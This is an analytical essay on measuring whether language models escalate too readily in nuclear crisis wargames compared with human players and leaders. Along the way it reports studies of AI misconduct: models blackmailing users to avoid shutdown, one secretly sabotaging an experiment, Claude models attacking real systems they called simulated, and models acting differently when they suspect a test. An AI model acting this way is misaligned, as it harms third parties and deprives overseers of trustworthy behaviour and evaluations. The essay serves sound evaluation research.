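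Of the 42 usable comparisons between a gamble with a consequence and the same gamble without one, 20 showed a statistically reliable difference. In 18 of those 20, the model was more cautious when there was a consequence. If the direction were random, at least 18 of 20 would point the same way only about once in 2,500 tries. Some comparisons share a baseline, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

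The changes were modest and differed between models. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when tokens meant money for a person, so on a gamble worth $100, it would give up about $6.70 more to avoid the risk. Its choices did not shift when the consequence was processor cores or steering. Opus 5 responded to both but not to the money, perhaps because it was already cautious with a person's money. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any consequence.

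Some models chose differently for themselves than for a human, even when the choice had no consequence. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a human. Opus 5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while four of the nine models made no clear distinction. Some wargame studies ask a model to lead a country, and others ask it to advise a human leader. A model might take different risks in the two roles even if the crisis and the stakes were identical.

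The researchers also increased the sums, using dollars instead of tokens. The gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, and its two possible payoffs were always 50 percent below and 50 percent above that average. The table shows roughly what share of the average payoff four frontier models would give up to receive a guaranteed amount instead.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Sure sum equivalent to the $10 million gamble |
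|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality throughout.

Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as cash prizes grew but hardly changed when the larger prizes were hypothetical. The frontier models became more cautious as the stakes grew even though all the dollars were imaginary, so in this respect they resembled people playing for real money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human behavior described in their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful as the consequences grow. The comparison with people is loose because Holt and Laury's prizes were far smaller, and imaginary millions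 might have made their participants more cautious too.

If the resemblance extended to crises, a model might respond to an imaginary war much as it would to a real one, while human players did not. Its m would then be small and h might be large, so results from the shared game would be a misleading guide to how the model compares with leaders. But coin flips are very different from crises, and more caution about gambles does not necessarily mean less escalation.

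### Realistic detail

Mikaelson and colleagues also replaced the bare gambles with thirteen realistic stories. In one, a fund manager invests teachers' pensions. In another, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules for how many decisions it may make without human review. Most of the five models were close to risk-neutral in most stories. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six stories, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly risk-averse only in the pension story.

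The models approached the story about human review very differently. One option let the AI system make 14 of every 100 decisions alone. The other gave it an even chance of making either 80 or 10 alone, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, explaining that it should not try to maximize autonomy. Gemini and GPT-5.6, which were offered a guaranteed 34 instead of 14, calculated the average and took the gamble. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal why a model made its choice.

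Older models responded more to the stories. After allowing for the size and spread of the payoffs, the researchers found that context shifted the choices of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 of 21 situations and those of GPT-4o in 10. It shifted their successors' choices in only one, the pension story. Findings about how much an older model responds to the description of a crisis may therefore not apply to its replacement.

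None of this isolates the effect of real versus hypothetical stakes, because the stories added detail, a purpose and sometimes legal duties all at once, and any of these could change what a sensible adviser would recommend. Mikaelson and colleagues say it is unclear what it would mean for a model to treat a task as real, and they take no position on whether the models did so.

### Harmful requests described as real or hypothetical

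In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They tested one small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was described as real or hypothetical. The model refused outright on 16.5 percent of the real versions and 10.7 percent of the hypothetical ones.

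The model refused the hypothetical versions less often than the real ones, but it complied with them at almost the same rate (11.4 percent versus 11.2 percent). Ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference in refusals, rising from 72 percent of responses to the real versions to 78 percent for the hypothetical ones. The label clearly affected how the model responded, but it is hard to say whether it made the model more dangerous.

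The researchers then tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four other framings. Of the 140 comparisons between a model's answers to the original requests and its answers under one of the other framings, only 21 showed a statistically significant change in compliance. That count depended on the grading method, and a simple keyword search found only one. Most models showed no clear response to any framing, though a test with 200 requests can miss small effects.

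Some of the changes that did appear were large. One mid-size model, Qwen2-7B, complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical. Across all 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0 percent to 12.2 percent when the prompt described the situation as real. It fell almost as far, to 13.2 percent, when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer.

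A warning about a test and a claim that the situation was real moved the models in the same direction, perhaps because both imply that the answer matters. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model behaves well when the prompt hints at a test and badly when the prompt describes the situation as real.

These figures also don't measure escalation rates. A model should usually refuse a request for help with a crime, whereas a leader in a crisis has to choose something, and even doing nothing has consequences.

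### When a model says that a scenario is real

Some researchers have looked at what models say about their situation instead of varying what the models are told. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up a 2025 study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the earlier study, models with simulated jobs sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. One of them, Claude Opus 4, misbehaved more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said the scenario was a test.

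This result suggests that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, in which case a wargame would make it look safer than it is. But the belief was not randomly assigned. The model stated its belief and acted in the same run, so something else may have influenced both.

Suppose a model reasons at length in half of its runs, and in those runs it suspects a test 80 percent of the time and resorts to blackmail 10 percent of the time. In the other half, it suspects a test 20 percent of the time and resorts to blackmail 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that suspicion has no effect on blackmail. Across all runs, the blackmail rate would still be 50 percent when the model did not suspect a test and 20 percent when it did. A reader who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that convincing the model a scenario is real would make it more likely to resort to blackmail.

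The pattern did not recur in the 2026 follow-up. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it raised the possibility that it was being tested, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. Lynch and colleagues call this weak evidence, and with so few runs, the true effect could go in either direction.

Baek and colleagues propose that a model that recognizes a test may misbehave because researchers seem to want it to. Their evidence is indirect. For example, they found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs that they were being evaluated. If this also happens in wargames, a model might escalate because the briefing reads like the start of a study about escalation. The game would then exaggerate the model's aggression, the opposite of what the blackmail result suggests.

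### Models that treated real systems as a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outside organizations during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

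In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, the company withdrew that explanation as too confident, because it relied on what the models had said. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward calling the environment simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models pursued the task recklessly.

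The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1 percent that way.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with edited evidence. This is closer to an experiment than sorting runs by what a model says, because the researchers controlled the information. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 said it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of replays either way.

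Stating clearly that the system was live on the public internet had a much greater effect. The model then abandoned its original course in every replay, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but their effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

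The replays suggest that realistic details in a crisis game may not change a model's behavior, even if they change how it describes the situation, so researchers need to state plainly whether the stakes are real. The replays also suggest that a statement in the opening briefing may lose its influence over a long game. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the statement on later turns.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. In replays, it went ahead much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. A model advising a government on military action would usually have that government's authorization, so this source of restraint might be missing in a real crisis.

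The incidents do not measure how often models mistake reality for a test. Anthropic searched specifically for cases in which a model had reached the internet, and a later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. The models had also been instructed to break into computers and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. The replays began only after the model had chosen a course of action. Still, the incidents show that a model does not necessarily become careful once its actions have real effects.

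### Crisis games and the missing experiment

A small test in the appendix to the eight-nation study by Rivera and colleagues comes closest to a crisis game that varied whether the stakes were described as real. They normally told each model that its actions would "have real-world consequences". In one variation, they added a sentence saying that this was purely a simulation with no impact on human lives. They ran ten simulations of each version with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

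The added sentence did not significantly change any model's average escalation score. GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent and nuclear actions, the opposite of what we would expect if imaginary stakes make models bolder, but the researchers were unsure of this result. Another variation warned the model that a nuclear strike on its nation would shut it down permanently, which did not significantly change the average score either.

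These results are weak evidence that the description makes no difference. Rivera and colleagues report adding the sentence about a simulation but do not mention removing the one about real-world consequences, so the prompt may have contained both. Ten runs are also too few to detect small effects reliably. If the scores varied as much as in the main experiment, there was only an even chance of detecting a change of about 20 percent in GPT-3.5's score, 32 percent in GPT-4's or 48 percent in Claude 2's. All three models are now several generations old.

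Other crisis studies leave the question open. Lamparth and colleagues told the models in their Taiwan game that the crisis was "purely hypothetical", but did not run a version that called it real. Comparing their results with those of Rivera and colleagues would not help, because the two games differ in almost everything else. Payne varied how much each side stood to lose, and Jensen and colleagues added statements that the state's survival was in danger, always with a reminder that a nuclear strike was possible. Both changed the stakes within the story, but neither varied whether the model was told that the story was real.

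Refusals make it harder to compare how models act under real and hypothetical stakes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two invented countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. When researchers asked directly about launching a strike, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Escalation rates from the game therefore don't reflect the models' tendency to refuse when asked directly.

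Leaving out refusals would distort a comparison between real and hypothetical versions. Suppose a model answers in all 100 games described as exercises and recommends a strike in 20. In 100 games described as real, it refuses 60 times and recommends a strike in 10 of the other 40. The strike rate among its answers would rise from 20 to 25 percent, even though it recommended half as many strikes. Researchers would need to report refusals separately and decide in advance how to count them.

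Refusals can also depend on trivial details, such as the order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused in so many runs. In the story about human review, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. If a crisis game listed its orders in a different sequence in the real and hypothetical versions, researchers could mistake an effect of the sequence for an effect of the stakes.

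No published crisis game appears to have tested whether current models act differently when told clearly that the crisis is real than when told it is an exercise. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning one of the two statements, repeating it every turn, keeping everything else the same, and asking the model afterwards whether it had treated the game as a test. They would need about 1,100 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the escalation rate from 20 to 25 percent, which is impractical with experts but feasible with models.

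Even a precise result would measure the effect of telling the model that the stakes are real, which may differ from m if the model does not believe it. The same method could not measure h, because wargame players told that their imaginary crisis was real would know that it was not.

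## When model escalation can be called excessive

People who call a language model too ready to escalate may mean that it escalates more than players of the same game, more than real leaders would, more than its instructions warrant, or more than is acceptable whatever people do. These claims need different evidence. Nobody can measure how differently players and leaders would act in a nuclear crisis, but this weakens only the comparison with leaders.

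| The model escalates more than ... | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| players of the same game | Enough games by both, with the same briefing, goal, options and length |
| leaders would | The comparison with players, plus a limit on the player-leader gap |
| its instructions warrant | An account of what the instructions call for, and the model's choices when they change |
| is acceptable | A standard with reasons behind it, and a count of how often the model breaks it |

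### Players, instructions and fixed standards

The comparison between models and human players is the easiest to support, because researchers can observe both. League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias toward action, which real crises do not. If a game pushes models and players toward action equally, researchers can still use it to see which escalates more.

The control team must also treat both sides alike, which is hard. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much a referee's rulings can vary. Scripted players took 378 actions over nine games, and a 20-sided die decided whether each action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only how the referee set the number that the roll had to reach. Rerunning the same AI referee changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when it could adjust a figure from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set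 the figure on its own.

A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only 8 because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. The average can therefore stay nearly the same even when many rulings differ. If a crisis depends on one of those rulings, such as whether a warning shot hits a ship, the referee may affect the escalation rate as much as the player does.

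To claim that a model escalates more than its instructions warrant, researchers have to work out what the instructions call for. A model told to settle a dispute on its own terms may be following that order when it starts a war. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model when there was no deadline. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75 percent of its games against other models. The scenarios also differed in other ways, but a player who wanted to win had little reason to prefer restraint.

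League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, such as an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the equilibrium is to strike first, the escalation comes from the game's rules, and a model that strikes first is playing well. But optimal play depends on how the game is scored. If civilian deaths don't affect the score, they don't affect the best strategy either, and a model that follows it might do exactly what its instructions warrant while behaving in a way nobody should accept.

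That last judgment requires a standard but no human players. Researchers should choose the standard before they see the results, so that they cannot set it just below whatever the model did. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, argues for evaluating models against legal and ethical limits, because a system that pursues only enemy casualties or territory may repeat old mistakes about wars of attrition.

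It is much easier to show that a model breaks a standard than that it meets one. Suppose researchers decide that a model may recommend a nuclear strike in at most one of 1,000 crises of a certain kind. Five recommendations in 100 runs would clearly show that the model fails. To show with 95 percent confidence that it passes, they would need about 3,000 runs with no such recommendation. Even then, the result would describe only the model's behavior in tests. To extend it to a real crisis, they would need to know m, the model's rate in a game minus its rate in a real crisis.

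### How far leaders would have to differ from players

The comparison with leaders combines a difference that researchers can measure with one that they cannot:

model − leaders = (model − players) + (players − leaders).

The last term is the player-leader gap. Suppose a model opens fire in 60 percent of games and human players do so in 35 percent, a difference of 25 points. If leaders in the same situation would open fire somewhere between 10 and 60 percent of the time, the player-leader gap could be anything from 25 points to −25 points, and the model's excess over leaders could be anything from 50 points to zero.

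The model is more aggressive than leaders unless leaders would open fire at least 25 points more often than players. Rubel, who thinks players are bolder than leaders, would expect the gap between the model and leaders to be larger than 25 points. Someone who thinks fear and exhaustion drive real governments to strike would expect a smaller gap, but would have to believe the effect is very large to conclude that the model is no more aggressive than leaders.

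A 25-point gap is larger than the 18-point difference between students who faced live mice and students who only read about them. But leaders and players differ in more than the stakes they face, and rates of nuclear use in human games have ranged from 8 percent at MIT to 73 percent in SIGNAL. The margin for error in this invented example's verdict is therefore reasonable but not safe.

The size of the excess is much less certain than its direction. The model opens fire six times as often as leaders would if their rate is 10 percent, but equally often if their rate is 60 percent. An author could defend saying that the model probably escalates more than leaders would, but not by how much.

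The players' rate appears twice in the equation and cancels out. Someone who already knew that the leaders' rate was between 10 and 60 percent could compare the model with leaders directly and get the same answer. Players help only if there is reason to think that their rate is close to the leaders' rate. If the two differ by at most g points, and D is the model's rate minus the players' rate, the model's excess over leaders lies between

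D − g and D + g.

The excess is certain to be positive only if g is smaller than D. If no value of g can be defended, the study compares the model with players and provides little evidence about leaders.

Sampling error makes D uncertain too. If the invented rates came from 100 games by the model and 100 by human teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for D would run from about 12 to 38 points. Running the model 1,000 times would narrow the interval only to about 15 to 35, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human teams. The extra runs would not narrow the 50-point range for leaders. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak many times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

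A very high escalation rate is easier to call excessive. If a model used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, its rate would be excessive unless human leaders would use them at least as often. Hardly anyone believes they would in a crisis like those governments have actually faced. But the comparison depends on the leaders being in the same situation as the model, and Payne's games reward escalation.

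### When unreal stakes cancel out

If unreal stakes distort the escalation rates of both models and human players, the distortions cancel fully only if m equals h, the player-leader gap. Researchers can defend the shared game by pointing out that neither side has anything at stake, but that doesn't show that m and h are equal.

To continue the invented example, suppose that the model would open fire in 50 percent of real crises and leaders would in 20 percent. Then m is 10 points and h is 15.

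| Comparison (invented figures) | Rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a game, players in the same game | 60% and 35% | 25 points |
| Model in a real crisis, leaders in a real crisis | 50% and 20% | 30 points |
| Model in a game, leaders in a real crisis | 60% and 20% | 40 points |

The defense is about whether the 25 points measured in the game are a good estimate of the 30 points in a real crisis. Here the game is off by only 5 points because the distortions nearly cancel.

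The defense does not apply when someone compares a model's play with leaders' real conduct. Only one side of that comparison comes from a game, so none of h cancels out. Payne makes this kind of comparison by judging simulated nuclear use against the world's record since 1945. Adding human players to the tournament would allow a fair comparison between models and players but would not make the comparison with history any fairer.

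The simpler claim, that the model would escalate more than leaders in a real crisis, holds as long as m − h is less than D, even if m and h differ. In the example, it would fail only if unreal stakes raised the model's rate by at least 25 points more than they raised the human rate.

Whether unreal stakes affect the model and humans equally also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. If unreal stakes doubled every escalation rate, the model would open fire in 30 percent of real crises and leaders in 17.5 percent. The model would still open fire about 1.7 times as often, but the difference would shrink from 25 percentage points in the game to 12.5 in real crises. Because a bias can cancel from the ratio and remain in the difference, an author needs to say which of the two the argument relies on.

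There is little reason to expect m and h to be equal, because even models differ from one another in how they respond to a prompt's description of the situation. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

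The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing to start a war, but the drop ranged from about 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell almost to zero. This suggests that no single correction would work for all models. In the same crisis, a model could look more aggressive than human players with one prompt and more restrained with another. The experiment does not measure m, however, because it did not compare real with imaginary stakes.

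### Claims about deadlines

Given Fitzgerald's distinction between levels and treatment effects, the cancellation has to be checked again for every treatment effect. For example, if a deadline raises a model's escalation rate more than it raises the players' rate, the claim that the model is too sensitive to time pressure needs its own evidence.

| Invented figures | No deadline | Deadline | Effect of deadline |
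|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the game | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Players | 35% | 40% | +5 points |
| Leaders | 20% | 45% | +25 points |

Compared with the players, the model overreacts to the deadline by 15 points. Compared with leaders, it underreacts by 5.

Researchers cannot run an experiment in a real nuclear crisis that gives only half of the leaders a deadline. The closest available check would be to add a deadline to a laboratory game such as Quek's and have people play it for real money and for imaginary money. If the deadline's effect differed greatly between the two versions, the claim that a model overreacts would be hard to defend.

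Researchers need to make a similar check on the model. In Chupilkin's experiment, the chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models with the plain prompt, but civilian casualties were the most influential for 12 when the prompt included the sentence about testing. Raising the chance of success from low to high increased the models' willingness to start a war by 1.14 standard deviations with the plain prompt and by 0.79 with the added sentence. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread, and Chupilkin calculated it separately for each prompt.) The effect of high civilian casualties hardly changed, at 0.81 and 0.88.

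A study that used only the longer prompt might report that most models prioritize civilians over winning, while one that used only the plain prompt might report the opposite. Chupilkin recommends that experiments vary whether the prompt mentions a test. A wargame study that compares models with people could similarly vary how the prompt describes the exercise and check whether the model still reacts to a deadline in the same way.

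### Which yardstick suits which use

Human players are the right yardstick for a model meant to replace them. Lamparth and colleagues expect governments to be tempted by this use, since wargames with people are slow and expensive and models could run through many more strategies. Such a model should reproduce the players' hypothetical bias, so one that behaved like a president in a real crisis would be a poor substitute, as would one that was much more aggressive than the players.

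Matching the players' average would still not be enough. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are. Suppose 35 percent of expert teams open fire because they see force as the only way to save the crew. A model could reach the same 35 percent by firing unpredictably, regardless of the danger to the crew, and its games would not help explain why teams fire.

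Other models play a particular government. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute ran with NATO defense attachés in November 2025. The game, set in an imaginary Arctic crisis, tested whether an AI system could credibly simulate a state's behavior. Such a system should be judged against the state it imitates. Too little escalation is as much of a fault as too much, because the attachés would learn to expect a milder opponent than the real one. Judging the system properly requires evidence about that state's leaders, so the player-leader gap is just as much of a problem here.

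Scale AI does not think AI should make nuclear decisions, and notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of those decisions. A model that advises a government needs a standard of sound advice. It should describe the options accurately, respect the leader's stated goals and the law, and point out consequences that a frightened or angry person might miss. It does not have to predict what the leader would do anyway. Wargame players and real leaders may both fall short of this standard of advice. In 1962, Nitze advised a more violent course than Kennedy chose, and a model that matched Nitze would have a human precedent but would not be a safe adviser.

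In a pilot project called MilBench, the US Army War College used its oral comprehensive examination to test models' advice, and no faculty member failed any of the commercial models. This suggests that the models can discuss strategy at the level the college expects. It does not show how often they would recommend force in a crisis, since a candidate can explain deterrence theory well and still misjudge when to make a threat.

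The effect of bad advice also depends on how often leaders follow it, which League and Dawson call uptake. Suppose a leader acting alone would escalate in a share L of crises, a model recommends escalation in a share M, and the leader adopts the model's recommendation in a share u of them, whatever it happens to be. The leader's new escalation rate is

(1 − u)L + uM,

an increase of u(M − L). If L is 20 percent, M is 60 percent and the leader follows the model a quarter of the time, the rate rises from 20 to 30 percent. If leaders tend to follow a model when it recommends restraint and ignore it when it recommends force, the same model could lower their escalation rate. An experiment that records only the model's recommendations can't distinguish these cases.

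### Stress tests and calibration

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe. Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test models that influence decisions. Matlin also argues that no game that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case, which is an argument, backed by auditable evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

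Matlin worries that language models can play the governments, rule on ambiguous moves and summarize the lessons, so their output decides both what a government attempts and what happens next in the simulation. Matlin names five ways this can go wrong: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. Epstein's results show why hidden rulings matter. If an AI referee tended to rule that limited strikes provoke a wider war, every player, including a human, would look more dangerous.

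The statistics of rare events support Matlin's distinction between exposing failures and certifying safety. A few reckless recommendations can show that a model breaks a standard, while thousands of good ones show only that failures are rare in the scenarios researchers thought to include, and real crises are often unprecedented. Further training does not solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues found that it shifts a model's strategic preferences without guaranteeing its behavior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no method to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use.

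Payne is more optimistic, arguing that AI simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. These patterns include the spirals that the political scientist Robert Jervis described, in which leaders misread each other's intentions and grow more hostile over a dispute that began mildly. A simulation without such misreadings would be a poor guide to a crisis between people.

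Calibration therefore makes sense for models that stand in for people. It could be harmful in a model that advises leaders, because a model that perfectly reproduced human reasoning would also reproduce the misunderstandings it ought to help them notice. Calibration also requires human behavior to copy, and there is almost none at the top of the escalation ladder. Researchers could use wargame players instead, but that would build the players' hypothetical bias into the model. Calibration is more realistic for blockades, mobilizations and other moves that governments have made many times.

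One objection to Matlin is that human wargames have informed policy for decades without safety cases, even though their control teams also make biased rulings. Matlin's demand for safety cases therefore looks like a double standard by League and Dawson's yardstick of human play. But League and Dawson also give a reason to hold models to a stricter standard than people. Human players have different backgrounds, so their errors partly average out over several games, whereas every copy of a model has the same biases. A government that used one model in all its games would repeat the same mistake each time.

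Matlin has the stronger case where a game would influence decisions about nuclear weapons, because the evidence needed for calibration does not exist there. Payne's proposal is still useful for research on how crises develop. Successful calibration at lower levels of escalation could also form part of a safety case, but it could not replace one, since a model that imitates people well during a blockade might imitate them badly after the first nuclear strike.

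### How to word a finding

A careful account of escalation separates what the models chose from what the game's rules caused. After Payne's study, New Scientist ran the headline "AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations". A critical blog post about the same 21 games, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focused on the simulated accidents, which caused two of the three full nuclear exchanges. Readers need to know how many strikes the models chose, how many the accident rule caused, and how many followed an accident by the other side.

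Jensen and colleagues keep the cautious phrase "can be more aggressive" when they summarize the Taiwan game. Saying that language models are more aggressive than humans would extend the result to models, people and crises that nobody tested.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which had models play a repeated game about mutual insecurity, is similarly cautious. It says such experiments can generate hypotheses and test intuitions but cannot replace history, formal theory or research with people. Epstein adds that authors should state how the referee ruled on moves, how often the same referee gave inconsistent rulings, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. One published finding from Epstein's exercise rested on only 15 rulings.

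For the invented game with 100 runs on each side, a careful report might read:

Given the same briefing, goal and list of orders, the model opened fire in 60 of 100 games and teams of security experts did so in 35 of 100, a difference of 25 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 38). The study did not measure what leaders would do. At these rates, the model would open fire more often than leaders unless they did so in at least 60 percent of games.

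A paper that calls the model too aggressive has to name a standard and show that the model broke it. For example, it could report that in 12 of the 60 games with gunfire, the model fired after the president had ordered the ships not to fire under any circumstances. The model would then have violated its instructions, even if real leaders would often have given a different order.
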